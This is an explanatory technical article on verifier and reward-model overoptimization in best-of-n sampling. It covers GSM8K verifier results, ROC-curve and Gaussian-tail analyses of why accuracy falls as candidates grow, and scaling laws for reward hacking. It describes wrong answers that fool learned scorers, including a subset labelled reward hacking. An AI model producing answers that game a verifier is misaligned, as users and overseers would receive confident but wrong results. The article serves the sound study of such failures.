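# Verifier overoptimization in best-of-n sampling

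## How a verifier picks answers, and what OpenAI found in 2021

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get more correct answers from a language model without changing it. The model writes n candidate answers to a question, a second model, called the verifier, scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring candidate. This works as long as the score tracks correctness, but a trained score never tracks it perfectly. With enough candidates, the search can begin to favour wrong answers that score well, and accuracy then falls as n increases. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), reported such a fall on grade-school maths problems.

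In one problem from their dataset, GSM8K, a kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two Bulldogs that each eat 3. The kennel needs 147 kilograms for a week (15 plus 6 a day, times seven). The researchers finetuned a language model with 6 billion parameters (6B) on problems of this kind, and in its one attempt it gave 49. A 175B model gave 56 because its solution left out the number of dogs. When a 6B model wrote 100 solutions and a second model ranked them, the top-ranked solution gave 147.

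The generator is the model that writes the candidate answers, and the verifier is a model trained to score how likely each candidate is to be correct. Best-of-n means sampling n candidates and returning the one with the highest verifier score. Later papers, such as *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), often call this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM. The name can be confusing because a reward model usually learns from human preferences between answers, while a verifier learns from labels of right and wrong.

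Selection could return 147 only because at least one of the 100 candidates had reached it. Coverage, or pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of the n candidates is correct. If a generator solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts contain a correct one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. To measure coverage without sampling afresh for every n, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, draw N samples per problem once, count the correct ones (Cᵢ for problem i), and average over the problems:

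$$\text{pass@}n = \frac{1}{\#\text{problems}} \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right)$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that n samples drawn from the N include no correct one. Coverage never falls as n grows, and no rule for picking among the candidates can have an accuracy higher than coverage.

How close a system gets to that bound depends on its verifier. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a base model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. Coverage at 32 samples was about 77%, and best-of-32 accuracy with a perfect checker matched it. Flipping a random 10% of the checker's verdicts cut that accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. A trained verifier's errors aren't random like these but depend on what the candidate looks like, which makes them more harmful when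 the verifier selects from many candidates.

Overoptimization means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the true result gets worse while the score still rises. In best-of-n, the highest score rises almost automatically as candidates are added, because a new candidate can never lower it. Someone who watches only the verifier's scores therefore sees only improvement, and needs problems with known answers to notice when the results start getting worse. Gao and colleagues later measured the same effect in reward models.

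### The training recipe

GSM8K contains about 8,500 human-written word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues split them into roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. The exact size of the test set is 1,319, according to *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026). In a final check, contractors still disagreed about the answer to 1.7% of a sample of problems, so even a perfect solver might score slightly below 100%.

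The procedure, which starts from models of the GPT-3 family, has five steps:

1. Finetune a model on the training problems and their written solutions for 2 epochs, that is, two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, roughly 750,000 in all.
3. Label a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, and incorrect otherwise.
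4. Train the verifier on the labelled solutions for one epoch.
5. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions, score them all and return the one with the highest score.

The two epochs in step 1 are a compromise. With longer training, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but its coverage over 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The model became overconfident and its samples became more alike, so a verifier had little to choose from. Anyone who tunes a generator only on single-sample accuracy can miss this drop in coverage.

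The verifier is itself a language model, usually the same size as the generator and initialised from it. Two additional parameters convert its output for one reserved token into a score. By default it produces a score after every token of a solution. Cobbe and colleagues compared this token-level design with a verifier that scored only the finished solution. The solution-level verifier learned faster at first but soon showed signs of overfitting, while the token-level one kept improving until late in training and ended ahead. They hypothesised that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning along the way, whereas a solution-level verifier can memorise the final answers of the training problems. They also tested dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. A dropout rate of 20% raised the solution-level verifier to about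 the level of the token-level one, but helped the token-level verifier only slightly. These results support the view that overfitting was the solution-level verifier's main problem.

### What a label by final answer leaves out

Step 3 takes little effort because a program can compare two numbers, but it ignores the reasoning before the final answer. One example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* asks how many more beads one sister has than the other, when Elizabeth has three packs of 20 and Margaret has seven. The generated solution subtracts seven from three, gets minus four packs, and concludes that Elizabeth has 80 more beads than Margaret, when she actually has 80 fewer. The solution still counts as correct because the number is right. A 175B verifier gave it a low score, which was sensible given the faulty reasoning but counted as a mistake by the final-answer standard.

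Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, call such solutions false positives. Their human annotators checked solutions with correct final answers for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misread concepts. They found these errors in newer models too, on harder problems than those in GSM8K. Drawing more samples did not eliminate the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes another type, in which the correct value appears after some confused algebra, with no steps leading to it.

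False positives harm a verifier through its training data, where bad reasoning is labeled "correct" because it reached the right final answer. The same reasoning will mostly produce a wrong number on other problems. False positives do not lower the test accuracy that Cobbe and colleagues report, and if anything inflate it, because their test also checks only the final answer.

### The gain at 100 candidates

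When trained on the full training set, the 6B generator and verifier with 100 candidates slightly outperformed a finetuned 175B model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that verification helped roughly as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. A finetuned 6B model without a verifier solved 20.6% of the test problems. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a set of problems and that its system scored 55% on the same set.

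The comparison is of model size, not computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so a 6B model that writes 100 solutions does more than three times the work of a 175B model that writes one of the same length, even without counting the verifier's computation. With small training sets, verification did not beat plain finetuning. The authors believed that the verifiers in those cases learned the training answers before they learned anything general about correct reasoning.

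These accuracies are now out of date, though the shape of the curve against n has held up better. Extrapolating from their finetuned models, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that finetuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) passed 80% with small language models, better training data and a verifier.

### The fall beyond 400

Cobbe and colleagues then kept the 6B models fixed and varied the number of candidates per test problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and declined beyond that. The verifier had trained on 100 solutions per problem, so at the peak it was ranking four times as many solutions per problem as it had seen in training.

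The researchers show the decline in a plot but give no figure for it in the text. They don't report accuracy falling back to the 20.6% of a single attempt, so the result is not evidence that heavy selection did worse than no selection. They used 100 candidates in most of their experiments because that number already captured most of the benefit, so there was little to gain between 100 and 400. Sampling error matters for differences this small. On 1,319 problems, an accuracy between 30% and 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, although comparing two values of n on the same problems removes part of that noise.

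The figure of 400 is specific to one generator, one verifier and one dataset. Hosseini and colleagues trained an ORM-style verifier on solutions from a 7B Llama 2 model, and on GSM8K it could not make effective use of more than 4 candidates.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Part of this explanation follows from the curve. Coverage cannot fall as n grows, so if accuracy falls, wrong candidates from the larger pool must have displaced correct winners more often than the reverse. The curve doesn't show that these solutions were adversarial, a word that usually describes an input somebody built to make a model fail. They were ordinary samples from a generator whose training never used the verifier's scores. The researchers inferred from the downturn that such solutions existed and published no analysis of the ones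 that won beyond 400 candidates, so it is unclear whether those winners had some feature in common or were unrelated scoring errors.

OpenAI's hand-picked examples show the kinds of mistakes a verifier can miss. In one, a diamond jewel costs $2,000, a gold one costs four-fifths as much, and a silver one costs $400 less than the gold. The generated solution correctly prices the gold jewel at $1,600, but then subtracts the $400 from the diamond price and gets a total of $5,200 instead of $4,800. A 175B verifier rated it correct. Apart from that wrong starting price, the arithmetic is correct and the solution is laid out like a good one. Verifiers also missed cruder mistakes. In a problem where Jeff and Brad divide $100, the solution that the 6B verifier ranked first gave Jeff $400. Neither example came from searching beyond 400 candidates, so verifiers evidently rank wrong solutions first well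 before accuracy starts to fall.

A further experiment suggests a possible reason. The researchers varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. Verification stayed effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They took this as a sign that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than a thorough check. This evidence is indirect, because a large generator also produces more correct candidates, which would favour that pairing however the verifier worked, and checking a solution may take less capacity than writing one. Still, a score based on surface cues would explain how the $400 answer came first.

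The same paper describes a partial remedy, presented as a way to raise accuracy further. Instead of returning the top-ranked solution, the system lets the highest-ranked solutions vote for their final answers. Accuracy was highest when the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates voted, or about the top 30 of 3,200 (less than 1%). A wrong solution with an unusually high score then loses unless other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer. But the verifier's scores still determine which solutions vote, so if several of them leave out the number of dogs in the same way, 56 can still win.

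## Why more candidates can lower accuracy

Best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows even when the verifier ranks answers well overall. A few wrong answers that outscore every correct one are enough to cause this. In a made-up example, 20% of the generator's samples on one problem are correct. Another 0.1%, called traps here, are wrong but score above all other samples. The remaining 79.9% are wrong and score below every correct answer.

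Best-of-n succeeds here when the candidates include no trap and at least one correct answer. The chance of drawing no trap is 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of drawing nothing but low-scoring wrong answers is 0.799ⁿ, so

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 0.999^n - 0.799^n$$

| Candidates | Best-of-n accuracy | Coverage | Chance of at least one trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 89% | 1% |
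| 24 | 97% | 99.5% | 2% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 400 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% | 63% |

Accuracy peaks near 24 candidates. Up to that point, extra samples help because they may supply the first correct answer. At 24 the pool almost certainly holds one, so another sample adds little, but it still has a 0.1% chance of being a trap. A single trap beats every correct answer in the pool, even at n = 1,000, when there are about 200 of them. Beyond about 1,600 candidates, best-of-n does worse than a single sample.

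The usual measure of ranking quality, the AUROC, does not detect this. It is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, and here it is 99.9%, because only one wrong answer in 800 is a trap. Inspecting samples by hand is also unreliable, since 100 samples from this problem have a 90% chance of containing no trap.

### Why an average over many problems falls more gently

A test set mixes problems with and without traps, and easy problems with hard ones. On a hard problem, coverage may still be rising long after accuracy on an easy one has peaked. Difficulty varies a lot in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of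 the 128 problems.

Suppose that half of a test set consists of problems like the one above. The other half are hard problems without traps, on which 0.5% of samples are correct and the verifier makes no mistakes. Accuracy on the hard half is 11% at 24 candidates, 87% at 400 and 99% at 1,000. The average over both halves is 54%, 77% and 68%, and it peaks at almost exactly 400. A test-set average can therefore keep rising up to 400 candidates even though accuracy on half of the problems has been falling since 24. The match with the peak that Cobbe and colleagues found is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.

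### The ROC curve and best-of-n accuracy

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the ROC curve, a tool from signal detection, to determine exactly which verifiers carry this risk. For a given score threshold, F is the share of wrong answers that reach it and T is the share of correct answers that do. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest moves the point (F, T) from the bottom left corner of a plot to the top right, tracing the ROC curve, T(F). A verifier that scores at random gives the diagonal, or chance line. The AUROC is the area under the curve.

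In the example, lowering the threshold first admits the traps, which are 0.125% of all wrong answers. The curve therefore stays at T = 0 until F = 0.00125 and then jumps to T = 1, so on a printed plot it would look perfect.

For a single problem, best-of-n accuracy depends only on this curve and on π, the share of samples that are correct. The formula is easiest to derive by asking how often a wrong answer wins. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. Let F be the share of wrong answers that score at least as high as this one. For a randomly drawn wrong answer, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The other n − 1 candidates must all score lower, and each does so with probability

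$$\psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F))$$

Averaging over F gives the error rate, and subtracting it from 1 gives the result of Dorner and colleagues:

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 1 - n(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{\,n-1}\,dF$$

With π = 0.2, this reproduces the example. For F below 0.00125, ψ equals 1 − 0.8F, and the integral over this range adds 1 − 0.999ⁿ to the error, which is the chance that a trap is present. For F above 0.00125, ψ equals 0.8(1 − F), and the integral adds another 0.799ⁿ. Subtracting both from 1 gives an accuracy of 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ.

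The formula also explains why the AUROC is a poor guide to accuracy at large n. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy by π(1 − π)(2 × AUROC − 1), which is 16 points in the example, so the AUROC is the only property of the verifier that affects that step. But as n grows, ψ raised to the power n − 1 shrinks to almost nothing except where ψ is close to 1, which means F close to 0. Accuracy at large n therefore depends almost entirely on the bottom left corner of the curve, which describes the verifier at its strictest thresholds and makes up very little of the area.

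### When accuracy can fall

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a problem's ROC curve is concave, best-of-n accuracy on that problem never falls as n grows. The curve's slope at any threshold is the density of correct answers at that score divided by the density of wrong ones. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, so a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one. According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, medical statisticians call such a curve "proper", and it never crosses the chance line. The example violates this condition in its first 0.125%, where the highest scores belong to wrong answers.

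If every problem's curve were concave, accuracy could not fall on any of them, so the average could not fall either. Unless the decline past 400 candidates in the 2021 result was sampling noise, the verifier must have had a non-concave curve on at least some problems. The theorem's converse does not hold, since accuracy can rise throughout even when part of a curve is not concave.

The condition applies to each problem separately, which makes it awkward to check. The usual ROC curve pools scores from all problems, so it partly reflects the verifier's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between candidates for the same problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 with pooled scores and 0.75 within tasks.

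Where accuracy ends up depends on the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0). If the curve starts at T = 0 and is smooth there, Dorner and colleagues show that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\text{accuracy}(n) = \frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

Accuracy approaches the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are correct, which is how Iyengar states the same limit. When 20% of samples are correct, a slope of 20 gives a limit of 83% and a slope of 4 gives 50%. A slope of 1 gives 20%, no better than a single sample, and a slope of 0 gives 0%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the slope is infinite or if some correct answers outscore every wrong one, so that the curve starts above zero. With any finite slope, accuracy levels off, while coverage can keep rising above that level.

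Verifier mistakes alone would only make accuracy level off, but it falls because best-of-n always picks the candidate with the top score. Iyengar proves that picking at random among all the candidates the verifier accepts gives an accuracy that, on a given problem, never falls as n grows. In the example, with the threshold just below the correct answers' scores, the accuracy of this rule would level off at 0.2/0.201, or 99.5%, because traps would be a tiny minority of the accepted answers.

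Dorner and colleagues tested their formula on a small set of GSM8K questions. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from Qwen3 and Llama models and had other models from these families score the answers. They then estimated each ROC curve and computed the accuracy it implied. The predictions closely matched simulated best-of-n. Because the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulation, the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a small sample is enough to estimate the corner of the curve and predict accuracy at large n.

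### A contest between two tails

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) relates the change in accuracy as n grows to the distribution of verifier scores. If π is the probability that a candidate is correct, about πn of the n candidates are correct and (1 − π)n are wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones, so at large n whether it succeeds depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

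Suppose both groups have Gaussian (bell-shaped) scores. The highest of m draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). The mean gives a group a fixed head start, while the term with the spread keeps growing. Whichever group has the larger spread eventually wins, however far behind it starts. Yano and colleagues distinguish four regimes:

| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Accuracy as n grows |
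|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the top-scoring candidate at large n almost always comes from the group with the higher mean. Even where accuracy does rise to 100%, the error rate with Gaussian scores shrinks only roughly as a power of n, whereas with a perfect checker it shrinks exponentially in n.

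The second row of the table is overoptimization. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal, ignoring the different sizes of the groups. With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong:

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = e^{r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

The crossover is highly sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. When the means differ by 1, it comes at about 7 candidates if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 if they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. Two verifiers with similar score histograms could therefore behave very differently at n = 1,000.

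The crossover n* differs from the n at which accuracy peaks, as Yano and colleagues point out. In the case with n* = 260, the spread is 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. If half of single samples are correct, evaluating the integral of Dorner and colleagues numerically gives a peak at about 15 candidates, with accuracy around 71%. Accuracy falls to about 64% at 260 candidates, and drops below the 50% of a single sample only after more than 3,000. Yano and colleagues found n* close to the best n in their simulations, so the gap must depend on the settings. The formula is better for judging whether a fall in accuracy is near or far off than for choosing n.

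### The two accounts agree

For two Gaussians, the ROC curve has a known form, given for instance in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*:

$$T(F) = \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(F)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_c}, \quad b = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_c}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Writing z for Φ⁻¹(F) and differentiating gives the slope:

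$$T'(F) = b\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(b^2-1)z^2 + 2abz + a^2\right]\right)$$

As F approaches 0, z goes to minus infinity and the z² term dominates. If wrong answers have the larger spread, b is greater than 1 and the slope goes to 0. Dorner and colleagues' limit formula then gives an accuracy of 0%, as in the tail model. If correct answers have the larger spread, the slope goes to infinity and the limiting accuracy is 100%.

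When b is greater than 1, the curve dips below the chance line in the bottom left corner, a shape that *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* calls a hook. The hook ends at z = −(μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and the same ratio determines n*. In the case with n* = 260, the hook ends at F = 0.0004, so it includes only about one in 2,300 wrong answers.

*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, which deals with diagnostic ratings, gives some reason to doubt that such hooks are real. It notes that hooks do not appear when researchers fit Gaussian curves to reliable data sets, and takes this as strong evidence that the true curves do not have them. But a study with a few hundred cases could not detect a hook this small, even though it affects a search through thousands of candidates. For verifiers, falling accuracy is also direct evidence of hooks, because accuracy cannot fall if the curve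 is concave everywhere.

### What real scores look like

Yano and colleagues tested their account on samples published by Brown and colleagues, which contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, the formal-proof benchmark MiniF2F and the programming benchmark CodeContests. Six general-purpose reward models scored the answers. These were not verifiers of the kind Cobbe and colleagues trained, so the results apply to such verifiers only by analogy.

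In 70.8% of cases, the scores had the dangerous pattern, in which correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread. Correct answers had the higher mean in 88.9% of cases overall. On GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the smallest Skywork reward model gave correct answers a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 1.9, while wrong answers had a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 5.3. All six reward models showed the pattern on that set. The exception was Skywork's 4B model, whose scores varied more for correct answers on both tabulated MATH sets, though not on GSM8K.

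For the four reward models with full results in the appendix, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at the largest n tested, 8,192. The 70.8% figure therefore should not be read as the share of problems on which accuracy falls. With the smallest Skywork model, average accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192. Over the same range, it dropped from 15.8% to 3.7% in the subset of cases that showed reward hacking. That subset is defined by falling accuracy, so the drop is expected, but it shows that a rising average can completely hide such a fall. The results at the largest n are also less reliable than they look. More than half of the draws of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 will contain the pool's single highest-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends heavily on whether that one answer is right.

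A larger variance doesn't guarantee a heavier upper tail. On the GSM8K set, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail at the low end for all six reward models. Part of their extra spread therefore came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-n sampling would never select. Because the Gaussian formula is symmetric, it would overstate the risk from this spread.

Tests of fit also suggest that wrong answers' scores are often not Gaussian. Yano and colleagues report these tests only for MATH answers from the model Pythia-12B. A Gaussian fit the scores acceptably on 45% of problems for one Skywork reward model, but on fewer than 5% for the reward model RAMO. Skewed distributions often fit better. The formula for n* does not hold for such scores, but the general argument about tails does, because it covers most continuous distributions. Yano and colleagues leave scores that are far from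 Gaussian to further work.

Verifiers that output something like a probability fit the Gaussian model even less well. *UniScale* (2026) reports verifier scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions. Correct answers averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and wrong ones averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall appear to hold. The formula gives a crossover at about 28 candidates, but it also implies that the two maxima meet at a score of about 1.36, on a scale that ends at 1. Correct answers in that data cluster just below 1, and accuracy at large n depends on how many wrong answers also score that high, which can't be determined from the means and standard deviations.

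## Where the peak falls: the scaling laws of Gao et al. and later measurements

The means and standard deviations of a verifier's scores don't predict well where accuracy will peak, so it helps to measure the curve directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for reward models and found a simple formula for the curve's shape.

Such measurements are expensive to make with human judgements, because the effects are small and each point on the curve needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6B reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project on following instructions, and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, supplied the proxy scores. In the main experiment, each proxy learned from 90,000 pairs of answers in which the label always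 favoured the answer with the higher gold score. The proxy then picked the best of n answers from a 1.2B generator, and the gold model scored the selected answers. As n grew, the average proxy score of the selected answers kept rising, while their average gold score rose, peaked and fell.

### How hard a search selects

The number of candidates is an awkward scale for this curve, because going from 1 candidate to 10 changes the output far more than going from 991 to 1,000. Gao and colleagues use the KL divergence instead, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the generator's own:

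$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_n}\left[\ln\frac{p_n(y)}{p_1(y)}\right]$$

Here p₁(y) is the probability that the generator writes answer y in one attempt, and pₙ(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns it. The average is over the answers that best-of-n returns. If selection doubles an answer's probability, that answer counts as ln 2, or about 0.69, in the average. The result is in nats because the logarithm is natural.

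For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner, the probability density at u is nuⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n candidates could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Therefore

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

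The formula doesn't depend on the verifier's scores, so a good verifier and a useless one give the same KL divergence at the same n. It assumes that no two candidates tie. If a generator often repeats itself, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives, and if it always writes the same answer, the divergence is zero at any n.

Gao and colleagues write d for √KL. They found that the gold score R, measured from the generator's average and in units of the gold score's standard deviation, follows

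$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast overoptimization reduces the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. (α/2β is the location of the maximum, though one caption in the paper calls it the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, which trains the generator on the proxy score instead of selecting among its answers, the curve R = d(α − β ln d) fitted better. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization across the two methods.

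Both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. β fell as proxies grew, so heavy selection caused less overoptimization with larger proxies. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but training for four epochs on the same data did not.

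Generator size mattered less. A 6B generator gained less from selection than the 1.2B one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so the result only weakly supports keeping n unchanged when the generator improves.

### A peak at 400 candidates, worked through

The law shows how flat such a peak can be. Suppose that it applied to a system whose peak is at 400 candidates, as in the 2021 experiment. This is an illustration, not a fit to that experiment. At n = 400, d is about 2.23, and this one number fixes the rest of the curve relative to its maximum:

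| Candidates | KL (nats) | d | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 78% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 98% |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99% |
| 3,200 | 7.07 | 2.66 | 96% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 83% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.99 | 4.47 | 0% |

Anything between about 110 and 1,800 candidates gives at least 98% of the maximum gain. If that maximum were 20 percentage points of accuracy, going from 400 to 3,200 candidates would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points. That is less than the standard error of 1.3 points on the GSM8K test set, so an experiment of that size could easily misplace the peak. Overshooting the peak mostly wastes computation. A system whose accuracy drops several points between 400 and 3,200 candidates does not follow this curve, and the trap example in the previous section shows that accuracy on individual problems can fall much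 faster.

### What carries over to verifiers

Jacob Hilton and John Schulman worked on both OpenAI papers, both used models from the GPT-3 family, and in both a fixed learned score led to a rise and then a fall. But Cobbe and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, while Gao and colleagues measured a graded preference. A graded score can improve a little with almost any better answer. On a hard maths problem, accuracy stays at zero until a correct candidate turns up, which may take hundreds of attempts, and the formula for R does not account for that delay. The formula also lets the reward fall without limit, whereas accuracy cannot go below 0%.

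The gold scores also differ, since GSM8K has real answers to check against, while Gao and colleagues use a gold reward model. They warn that their reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If a proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, the mistake counts as a success, so with human judges the score could start falling earlier or fall further.

One prompt in their data is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave the highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is evidently fallible too. The example also shows that the smooth curve, which is an average over many prompts,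 is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Why random noise is not enough

A natural first guess is that the proxy score equals the gold score plus random error, and that a hard search ends up selecting for the error. Gao and colleagues show that this cannot explain the fall if the error is Gaussian and independent of the gold score. Call the gold score X, the error Z and the proxy score X̂ = X + Z. If X is Gaussian as well, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x is

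$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(x - \mathbb{E}[\hat X]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of any proxy gain that is real. If the error varies as much as the gold score, the share is one half. It is never negative, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. For right-or-wrong answers, independent Gaussian error gives the scores of correct and wrong answers the same spread, so accuracy also rises, towards 100%, when correct answers have the higher mean.

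The errors therefore either have some other distribution or depend on the answer. Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the fall. A proxy is trained on typical answers but has to score the unusual ones that an extensive search finds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. β decreases as the proxy gets larger, which fits this explanation because a larger model may generalise better to unfamiliar answers, but Gao and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

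Independent errors with a different distribution could produce part of the same curve. If a few errors are enormous, best-of-n at large n selects the answer with the largest error in its favour, and the gold score falls back towards the generator's average. It cannot fall below that average, because for any given error a better answer still gets a higher score. So if best-of-n does worse than a single sample by more than sampling noise, the verifier's errors must depend on what the answers look like. Cobbe and colleagues report no such drop, so their result is consistent with both explanations.

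### How much training data a search can use

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL of at most K, they prove that the gain in gold score satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

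where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes Gaussian gold scores. Under that assumption, even a perfect selector can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations from K nats, which accounts for the initial rise with √KL in the earlier law. The limit on data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. A proxy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM answers that it has some information about and that suit the prompt. Selecting harder than that brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

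A 70B reward model supplied the gold score, and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters were trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew with √ln M about as predicted, and the fits explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. But plain ln M fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for a square root specifically. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40%.

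They advise letting K grow in proportion to ln M, so the sensible number of candidates grows as a power of the amount of data. The law describes how high the peak can be but not how the curve falls after it. It also concerns comparisons between answers, so it does not directly give n for a verifier trained on right-or-wrong labels.

### A successful forecast and a proof that forecasting is impossible

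Gao and colleagues chose their formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rises by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

Suppose a verifier's accuracy on a problem levels off below 100%. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any measured range of n, other verifiers exist whose accuracy matches it as closely as desired over that range but goes to 0% or 100% as n goes to infinity.

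Suppose that one sample in a million is wrong but outscores everything else. A search through 1,000 candidates includes such a sample only 0.1% of the time, so it barely affects accuracy up to that point. As n grows further, the chance of including one approaches 100%, and accuracy falls toward 0%. If the one-in-a-million sample is correct instead, accuracy rises toward 100%. With a concave ROC curve, accuracy can't fall as n grows, but small-n results still set no useful upper bound on accuracy at larger n.

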